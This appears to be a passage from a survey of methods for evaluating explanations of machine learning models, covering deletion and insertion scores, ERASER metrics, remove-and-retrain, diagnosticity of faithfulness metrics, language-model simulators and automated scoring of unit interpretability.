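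But the tasks also differed, because an investigator in an audit has to discover an unknown behavior, while Opus already knew the behavior and a possible cause. A tool might help with the first task and not the second, so the result doesn't show that natural faults are harder to find. The study also covers only behaviors that a prompt edit can change, where an investigator could simply try the edit. To separate the effect of the task from that of the type of fault, researchers would have to give the same investigators the same task with both planted and natural faults.

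## Scoring explanations without people

In all the tests described so far, a person or a language model had to use the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation instead applies a formula to the model and the explanation, mainly to measure how faithful an attribution is. The usual method is to remove the parts of the input that the attribution ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes.

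### Removing pixels and words

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the deletion and insertion scores for images. To calculate a deletion score, a program ranks the pixels by their attribution and records the model's probability for the class it predicted. It then sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, records the probability again, and continues until no pixels are left. If the probabilities are p₀, p₁, …, pₙ and each step removes the same number of pixels, the score is the area under the curve:

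(1/n) · Σₖ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ) / 2

A low score is good, because it means the probability fell quickly. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred background when restoring pixels because the classifier might label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. They replaced deleted pixels with zeros because blurring a small patch would remove too little, since a good classifier can fill in the details from the surroundings.

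*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion score of 0.27 for a photo of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model stops recognizing the bird. That is exactly right only if the predicted probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A model whose probability stayed at 0.27 until the last pixel was removed would get the same score, so it helps to publish the whole curve.

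For text, the standard metrics come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the highlighted words the probability is 0.30, and with only those words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, which is easy to misread in a table. An attribution scores every word instead of highlighting a fixed set, so DeYoung and colleagues calculate both metrics for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

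### Overlap with a known region

Localization metrics compare an attribution with a region that a person has marked as important. For images, the Pointing Game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the marked box. For text, DeYoung and colleagues count the words shared by the model's highlight and a person's highlight, then divide by the number of words in either. They count a result above 0.5 as a match.

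Wang and Wang showed with their digit model that such metrics can give exact attributions a score of zero. The metrics measure plausibility unless researchers know that the model relies on the marked region, for example because they planted a false cue there.

Plausibility and faithfulness scores can rank the same explanations differently. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each word. Attention weights matched the words people had marked more closely (0.417 versus 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 versus 0.129).

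### How the replacement value can reverse a ranking

A program can't leave a hole in an image, so it has to replace the pixels it removes with something. The choice of replacement matters even for a simple model. Suppose a model outputs 3a + 2b, which is 9 when a = 1 and b = 3. If zero replaces each value, removing a lowers the output by 3 and removing b lowers it by 6, so b seems more important. Now suppose the replacements are the average values instead, 0 for a and 2.5 for b. Removing a still lowers the output by 3, but removing b lowers it by only 1, so a seems more important.

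The deletion score also changes with the replacement. The table gives the area under the output curve (lower is better) for an attribution that ranks a first and one that ranks b first.

| Replacement | Output without a | Output without b | Output without both | Score, a ranked first | Score, b ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5.25 | 3.75 |
| Averages | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.50 | 7.50 |

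Both results are correct. Replacing b with zero measures how much b contributes in total, while replacing it with its average measures how much it matters that b is 3 rather than its usual 2.5. An evaluator has to decide which of these the explanation should convey.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) argue that, for linear models in general, what replaces deleted inputs determines which attribution methods score best. Using zeros favors methods that multiply each input by its gradient, while adding random noise favors methods that use the gradient alone. They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier with 11 kinds of replacement, and the deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement.

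For this reason, deletion scores from different papers are often not comparable. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with zeros, while *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average color for both deletion and insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score and reports results for two kinds of replacement.

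### Altered inputs are unlike the training data

The main problem with these metrics is that a half-deleted photo looks unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may change because the input is strange, not because the program removed something important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo with the average color, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new classifiers on photos altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels contained most of the information needed to classify the photos, so most of the drop came from the photos' unfamiliar look.

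This can make random attributions look good. Wang and Wang found that removing random pixels initially lowered a classifier's output faster than removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method. Grad-CAM marks broad, connected regions, while random removal scatters dots across the photo. Removing random pixels only within Grad-CAM's highest-ranked regions lowered the output faster than either approach alone. A deletion score therefore depends both on whether the attribution marks the right area and on how scattered its pixels are.

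The same problem is harder to see in the insertion score because its rankings barely changed with the replacement in the tests by Picard and colleagues. But insertion starts with an image in which every pixel is altered, and on average 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data.

Someone could also exploit the problem deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when words are missing from a text and changes the model's output only then. On a dataset of medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's performance on ordinary texts stayed the same.

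### Retraining and other repairs

Hooker and colleagues proposed a repair called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, researchers calculate attributions for every training and test image, then replace the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of each image's pixels with the average color. They train a model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the attribution method.

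This takes a lot of computation, because each combination of method and share needs its own models. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each combination on three datasets. Three widely used gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings, and usually worse, although all three had seemed to work without retraining. Two other methods did far better than random. Both combine attributions from several noisy copies of an image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

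However, retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose the original classifier relies on snow, and an attribution correctly marks it. A new classifier trained on photos with the snow removed can learn to use the animals' ears instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall, which gives the correct attribution a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide an effect until all of it is gone, so they test removing different shares of the pixels. The new model may also learn from the shape of the removed area, since a bird-shaped gray patch still indicates a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that the results partly reflect the structure of the data, however good the explanations are. It recommends also reporting how much each attribution varies from pixel to pixel, and urges similar caution with ROAD, the metric that Kazmierczak and colleagues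 compared with human ratings.

Another repair is to choose better replacement pixels. Picard and colleagues show that filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator fails for a classifier that relies on snow, because the generator would replace the snow with more snow. For each model, they instead create an image that brings the activations just before the model's output as close to zero as possible, and take the replacement pixels from that image. In their tests, this removed more information than the usual replacements did and kept the images closer to the training data. They didn't test whether the method gives better scores to explanations known to be faithful.

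For text, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed removing words only partially. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. If an attribution gives a word a score of 0.8, the paper's version of comprehensiveness sets each of those numbers to zero with probability 0.8, and its version of sufficiency does so with probability 0.2. Because every word's score affects the result, the metrics can distinguish two attributions that highlight the same words but weight them differently.

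### Testing the metrics against random explanations

These metrics can contradict each other. For the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that one metric ranked LIME's explanation best of four and sufficiency ranked it worst. To decide which metrics to trust, they introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

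D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows for certain which explanations of a neural network are faithful, so Chan and colleagues assumed that explanations from LIME and several other methods are more faithful than random scores. They prove that if this assumption is wrong for less than a fraction ε of the pairs, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two kinds of text classifier, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). The table shows average diagnosticity and how many times the classifier has to run for each explanation.

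| Metric | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation between words' scores and the output as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between words' scores and the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

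Guessing would score 50%. Removing one word rarely changes the model's answer, so the last metric usually gives both explanations the same result. Chan and colleagues count these ties as failures, which is why the metric scores far below 50%. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and take little compute.

But this is an easy test. A metric that separates LIME from random noise may still not show which of two reasonable methods is more faithful. The assumption behind the test is also uncertain, since Hooker and colleagues had found some popular methods no better than random on images.

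The results also held up poorly in a similar test by Zhao and Aletras, where ordinary comprehensiveness averaged only 39.4% and sufficiency 34.9%. On the two datasets that both studies tested with BERT, comprehensiveness scored about 75% in the first study and about 41% in the second. Zhao and Aletras used other attribution methods and set negative metric values to zero, which can create ties, but it is unclear whether these differences explain such a large gap. Partial removal raised the averages to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and 46.2% for sufficiency, still close to guessing.

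### Testing the metrics with edited knowledge

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided the need for random explanations by controlling the information a language model relies on. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer, then asked both "Is Rihanna a singer?" Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The rationale "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the first copy, a good metric should score that rationale higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

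In the main experiments, the researchers made these edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the rationales themselves instead of having the model write them. They tested metrics for rationales, not deletion or comprehensiveness, so their results can't confirm or refute those of Chan and colleagues.

Several of the metrics alter a model's chain-of-thought reasoning and measure how its output changes. If the model relies on the reasoning, cutting it short, replacing it with dots or adding mistakes should change the output, but paraphrasing it should not. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words influenced both the answer and the rationale. Simulatability here means how much the rationale helps another model predict the answer. The table shows diagnosticity in percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order.

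| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting reasoning short | 75.2 / 41.6 | 50.1 / 30.0 | 46.8 / 28.6 | 49.0 / 46.5 |
| Replacing it with dots | 82.4 / 28.0 | 55.4 / 55.1 | 43.2 / 26.6 | 51.5 / 47.0 |
| Adding mistakes | 49.3 / 40.5 | 58.0 / 59.9 | 57.9 / 41.7 | 44.0 / 55.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 56.1 / 56.3 | 56.1 / 50.9 | 60.9 / 58.1 | 51.0 / 53.5 |
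| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 55.9 / 59.8 | 31.8 / 93.9 | 53.9 / 50.6 | 49.0 / 54.0 |
| Simulatability | 1.3 / 7.7 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 0.5 / 2.0 |

No metric was reliably better than guessing. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 50% in all eight cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. No metric was significantly better than guessing on multi-step reasoning, although that task had only 200 examples.

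Some metrics that worked for one model failed for the other. On a fact-checking task, the metric that replaces the reasoning with dots gave the faithful rationale the better score 82.4% of the time for Qwen but only 28.0% for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting reasoning short can produce text unlike anything the model was trained on, which is also the problem with half-deleted photos.

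The results for simulatability are near zero mostly because it can take only a few values, which often produces ties, and the formula counts ties as failures. When the researchers scored the first metric in the table by whether the answer changed instead of by how much the answer's probability changed, the metric's result for Qwen on fact checking fell from 75.2% to 3.0%.

The analogy results are the least trustworthy. If an edit works, the model should assign the matching rationale a higher probability than the other one. It nearly always did for fact checking but did so less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The 93.9% for CC-SHAP may therefore be weak evidence about faithfulness.

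### What these scores can settle

A faithfulness score is most convincing when it rules out a bad method. If an attribution method scores no better than random rankings or an edge detector, both under several kinds of replacement and after retraining, there is little reason to believe it reflects the model. Researchers can also use the scores to answer a narrow question, such as which pixels would lower the output most if replaced with the average color.

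A high score is weaker evidence, because some methods score well simply because of how they are defined. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that if a deletion score uses changes in probability, a method that measures the effect of setting features to zero should in theory get the best possible score. Some researchers check whether an attribution's scores add up to the change in the output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to satisfy this rule pass automatically.

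Even a deserved high deletion score doesn't show that people can use the explanation, because the score depends only on how the attribution ranks the pixels. A clear heat map and a list of 50,176 numbers, one for each pixel of a small photo, would get the same score if they ranked the pixels in the same order. The score also doesn't depend on the task someone needs the explanation for.

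## Using language models in place of human participants

Researchers can test explanations without recruiting people by using a language model as the simulator. The language model reads an explanation and predicts the explained model's outputs, and the researchers compare its accuracy with and without the explanation. Unlike a deletion score, this test requires the explanation to be read. People could take the same test, but a language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Higher accuracy with the explanation doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation would help a person, or even that it gave the simulator any information about the explained model.

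### Correcting the score for leakage

With people, researchers can prevent leakage by hiding explanations during the test. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues instead left them visible and corrected the score afterwards. They trained a small language model called T5 to act as the simulator. In one task, it predicted answers to commonsense questions with three options.

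T5 predicted each answer three times: from the question and the explanation, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. An explanation's gain is 1 if adding it to the question turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking the answer if T5 gets the answer right from the explanation alone.

For example, one question asked when people buy more products, and the answer to predict was "economic boom". The human-written explanation was "being able to use", the text of a different option. It did not leak the answer, and its gain was −1 because it changed T5's prediction from correct to wrong.

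Let G₁ be the average gain of the leaking explanations and G₀ the average gain of the others. The leakage-adjusted score gives both groups equal weight:

LAS = (G₁ + G₀) / 2

Suppose 80% of explanations leak the answer, with an average gain (G₁) of 0.30, and the other 20% have an average gain (G₀) of −0.05. The raw gain is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.23, while the adjusted score is (0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.125. It is best to report G₁ and G₀ as well, since neither the raw gain nor the adjusted score shows that the explanations that didn't leak the answer made predictions slightly worse.

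The adjustment reduces the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it, because T5 can still copy the answer from a leaking explanation, and the resulting gain counts for half of the score. The score can also be noisy. If 97% of explanations leak, as in one of the paper's datasets, each non-leaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as each leaking one. Because there are only three options, T5 will also guess some answers correctly from explanations that contain no clue.

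### Predicting answers to related questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reduces leakage by testing each explanation on questions other than the one it was given for. It measures counterfactual simulatability, or whether an explanation of one answer lets people infer the model's answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is mostly Muslim and that pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but when asked whether it was, GPT-4 answered "no".

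In their procedure, a language model writes six or ten related questions for each explanation, depending on the task. For each question, the simulator decides whether the explanation implies a particular answer. The researchers discard the questions for which it implies none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions for which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer. Generality measures how varied those questions are:

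generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words across both, ignoring very common words. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that applies only to nearly identical questions can have high precision but will have low generality.

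Simulators must follow the explanation even if they disagree with it, and fill any gaps with common sense. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, the simulator should predict that the model will say pigs can use them. People still disagree about what an explanation implies. After a model compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some people thought they could infer its answer about turtles and sharks, and others didn't.

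Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models could replace human simulators by measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On factual yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people (0.486) almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.504), while GPT-3 did worse (0.339). On a task about which of two replies a model prefers, GPT-4 matched the human level mainly because people agreed so little with each other (0.265, compared with 0.296 between GPT-4 and people).

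In another check, the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the metric can detect very bad explanations. Normal explanations had a precision of about 80% on the factual questions, and chain-of-thought reasoning was not substantially better than explanations written after the answer. Precision was also unrelated to plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

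However, precision includes no comparison with predictions made without the explanation. Random guessing is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, and knowing the model's first answer may improve predictions further. A precision of 80% therefore doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

### Larger gains for language models than for people

Hong and Roth's January 2026 study added a comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered factual yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. Two language models that the researchers call judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, then predicted the answers to follow-up questions both ways.

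Chain-of-thought reasoning raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and explanations written after the answer raised it by 31.5. The stronger judge gained 14.9 and 15.6 points. The 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers gained only 2.0 points, even though the explanations made them much more confident. The human results cover 700 predictions with explanations and 700 without. If these predictions were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 2.6 points, so the true gain could easily be zero.

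Much of the gap between judges and people may come from the scoring. A judge could answer that it was unable to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose "yes" or "no". In one condition, GPT-4's chain-of-thought reasoning raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%, mainly because the judge attempted 91.4% of the questions instead of 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had guessed at random on the rest, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, which is less than half the reported gain.

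(Some of the paper's figures for the judges can't be right. In one row, the judge attempts 69.8% of the questions but answers 72.7% of them correctly. The average gains are therefore approximate.)

The gains also depended on how the researchers made the follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the seven sets. For the other four, the researchers:

- changed an assumption, for example by asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 meters higher
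- replaced a key term, such as "car" with "sports car"
- changed a quantity, such as "all birds" to "some birds"
- added relevant facts to the question.

The table shows the gains from GPT-4's explanations in percentage points. For the judges, these are averages over the two kinds of explanation.

| Follow-up questions | Weaker judge | Stronger judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | +30 | +20 | −2 |
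| Written by GPT-4 | +32 | +17 | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | +34 | +19 | 0 |
| Changed assumption | +30 | +22 | +4 |
| Replaced term | +35 | +20 | +4 |
| Changed quantity | +28 | +22 | +2 |
| Added facts | +22 | +1 | +6 |

Explanations helped people most on questions with added facts, but helped both judges least on those questions. Each human result covers only 100 questions, so a gain of six points means six more correct predictions. Even so, the judges' results would have been a poor guide to which questions could show a benefit for people. The stronger judge gained little from explanations on the questions with added facts because it was already right about 80% of the time without them.

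The weaker judge made the same prediction as the people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random guessing would match 50% of the time. Averaging the paper's results for the stronger judge gives about 57% in both conditions, so the more capable model was no better as a substitute for people.

### Explanations that supply missing facts

Explanations can also raise a simulator's score by giving the simulator information about the subject of the questions instead of about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared attributions with rationales on questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other.

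To compare the two kinds of explanation, the researchers turned attributions into text. One version quoted the highest-scoring sentence in the passage, another named the highest-scoring word, and a third gave both. In a fourth version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution as a fluent sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

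| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Rewritten attribution | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Chain-of-thought reasoning did much better than rationales written after the answer, although the January study had found no such advantage. The attributions rewritten as fluent text did worse than a plain quotation of the top sentence.

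According to the paper's appendix, GPT-5-mini was not given the Wikipedia passage. An explanation that quotes or summarizes the passage can therefore provide facts GPT-5-mini needs to answer the next question, even if it contains no information about how the explained model works. A randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy for Llama by 4.5 points. The sentence ranked highest by attribution raised it much more, perhaps because the attribution reflected what Llama relied on, or because that sentence was more likely to contain the next answer.

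GPT-5-mini also predicted a model's answers nearly as well when given another model's reasoning instead of that model's own. Its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points with Llama's own reasoning, 22.8 with Qwen's and 19.0 with Mistral's. Across the three models, another model's reasoning produced 79% to 98% of the gain from the model's own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task rather than information specific to the model.

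The size of the gain also depended on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers instead, chain-of-thought reasoning still helped most (17.9 points), but the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. When given the top sentence, the two simulators made exactly the same prediction only 28.6% of the time.

Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each larger model's answers, with or without its explanations. Training on chain-of-thought reasoning raised the small model's agreement with Llama's answers to new questions by 15.3 points. Training on the top sentences changed agreement by at most one point for any of the three models. Sentences that help a simulator when it reads them may therefore be of little use for learning how a model behaves.

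### Simulators that bypass the explanation

If the simulator can do the explained model's task itself, it may not need the explanation. This is a serious problem for ConSim, a 2025 test that uses language models to evaluate concept explanations. The simulator reads an explanation of a text classifier, in some versions also sees 20 examples with the classifier's outputs, and then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. The classifier gets about half of the new texts wrong, so a simulator that always gives the correct label should score only 0.5.

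*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with different classifiers and simulators and extended it to attributions and rationales. Concept methods ranked broadly as they had in the original, with SAEs near the top and two simpler methods near the bottom. But simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they were given only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations. To score 0.7, a simulator must make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts that the classifier gets wrong. This can happen if the same texts are confusing for both.

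For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally raised the score by only one to three points, and rationales did not reliably help. The fourth and weakest simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. On movie reviews, all four simulators mostly gave the correct label instead of predicting the classifier's, so they agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. Explicitly telling one simulator to reproduce the classifier's outputs, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

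The content of an explanation could make little difference to a method's score. In one comparison, a classifier used biographies to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another only listed academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against that label. Both methods scored 0.712 on these biographies.

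Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators may be taking a shortcut by solving the task directly, but they acknowledge that their results don't prove the explanations went unused, since some explanations may contain little useful information. The clearest gains came with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is harder. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might behave differently.

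ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1" so that a simulator couldn't answer by solving the task. The simulator must then work out what each label means. To test this change, Poché and colleagues added a deliberately uninformative explanation that only names the class, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". This explanation beat every real concept method, scoring 0.022 above the best of them and 0.138 above no explanation. When the simulator could see the real class names, the same explanation was no better than none. Hiding class names therefore stops the simulator from answering by solving the task, but it also rewards explanations for revealing what the labels mean.

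The researchers recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test, adding a baseline that only leaks the labels, and choosing new or difficult tasks. They also advise using several capable simulators, reporting each one's results separately, and repeating the test enough times to get stable estimates.

### The choice of simulator can reverse the result

Mayne and colleagues report more encouraging results for rationales. Every model they tested wrote explanations that improved other language models' predictions of its behavior by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion held when they changed the simulators or the prompts, or used chain-of-thought reasoning instead. Very weak models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest level of ability, larger models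 were not consistently better.

Karvonen and colleagues did not find the same benefit in August 2026, when they studied unexpected behavior in real conversations. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They predicted no better with the model's ordinary explanations than with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain the difference, since Mayne and colleagues had models explain classifications of structured data.

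The researchers then trained two Qwen models to explain their own behavior, using the results of thousands of earlier experiments with edited prompts. The trained models' explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. The models confidently described specific edits that would change their behavior, but they were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, so misleading explanations could reduce their accuracy more. Testing only weak simulators would have made the training look successful.

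However, a weak simulator doesn't always benefit more from explanations. In the ConSim replication, Llama 3.1 8B did worse with them. Researchers therefore can't use a simple rule to correct for a simulator's strength. They also can't assume that the strongest simulator is most like the intended reader, who may have much less background knowledge.

### Training models to improve the score

Researchers can also use a simulator's predictions as a training signal. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one of the answers. A simulator read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would have answered without the cue. They rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. If the reasoning misled the simulator, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence,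 and they trained the model on successful rewrites.

The score was the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator recognized that a cue had changed the answer, and how often it recognized that a cue had not. Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. Explanations that mention every cue would not score well, because the second rate would be low.

The improvement was much smaller on ordinary related questions, where the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. It did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for it. The model may have learned to report a particular kind of influence without becoming much better at explaining its answers in general. A model trained on a simulatability score therefore needs testing on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

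Hase and Potts also made it harder for a simulator to pass their test without using the explanation. Among the ordinary questions, they kept only those that the simulator and the explained model answered differently. A simulator that uses its own answer as its prediction will be wrong on these questions, so it needs help from the reasoning.

### Checks for an evaluator to run

Before trusting a gain, an evaluator should replace the explanation with several controls and run the same simulator on the same questions.

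| What the simulator sees instead | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The simulator can predict the model from the question alone |
| A random explanation in the same format | Any extra text of this kind helps |
| Another model's explanation of the same input | The benefit comes from facts about the task |
| Only the answer or the class name | The explanation works through leakage |

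The simulator should receive all the input given to the explained model, including any passage or earlier conversation. It should also be required to answer every question. If it is allowed to decline, the evaluator should report how often it declines and how accurate it is when it answers.

Test questions should include many on which the simulator's own answer differs from the model's. If an evaluator keeps only questions that the simulator got wrong once without an explanation, the simulator may get some of them right the second time by chance, because its answers can be inconsistent. The evaluator should therefore measure the baseline with a fresh run after choosing the questions.

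The evaluator should repeat the test with simulators of different strengths and from different developers, and publish each one's accuracy with and without explanations. Averaging their scores would hide cases where an explanation helps some simulators but not others.

A claim about people still needs a test with people, using some of the questions given to the language model and the same rules for answering. A small pilot can reveal confusing questions, but it can't confirm a small gain in accuracy. A study needs about 1,500 independent answers with explanations and another 1,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level.

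## Scoring descriptions of a network's internal features

Researchers who study a network's internals often want to explain a single unit (one neuron or channel) or SAE feature rather than the network's outputs. The explanation is usually a set of images that strongly activate the unit or feature, or a short description such as "names of football positions". A good explanation should let someone predict which new inputs will activate the unit or feature.

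### Asking people what activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could predict which images activate a unit. For each unit, participants saw the nine images that activated it most and the nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images and picked the one they thought activated the unit more strongly. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5.

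More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine image models, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photos as explanations, every model scored about 0.8. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, even though the models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and some had trained on 400 million images instead of one million. Photos also helped people more than synthetic images generated to activate a unit strongly.

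The 0.8 comes from an easy version of the task, in which one of the two new images was among the most activating in the dataset and the other was among the least. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photos and almost to chance with synthetic images. The units people understood well in the easy version were not always the same as in the harder versions. People can apparently recognize what activates a unit most without understanding how it responds to more ordinary images.

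### Replacing people with a measure of image similarity

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that picks whichever new image looks more like the strongly activating ones. The program matched people's choices moderately well in the early layers of one network (an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not in later layers.

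Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, got much closer with DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to match human judgments. For a new image q, let d(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If q₊ is the right choice and q₋ the wrong one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

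p = σ(α · [d(q₊) − d(q₋)])

where σ converts any number into a probability and α is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the units people had already judged. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images.

Across individual units, the score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80. A perfect predictor would have reached about 0.82, because only about 30 people had judged each unit. The correlation between averages for whole models was 0.98, but two of the models were tested repeatedly in different settings. The nine models themselves barely differed, so differences between settings may have made a high correlation easier to achieve.

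The researchers also used the score to predict which units people would find easy or hard. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and tested 236 new participants on them. People had not seen any of these units before. They did best on the units the program had rated easiest and worst on those it had rated hardest.

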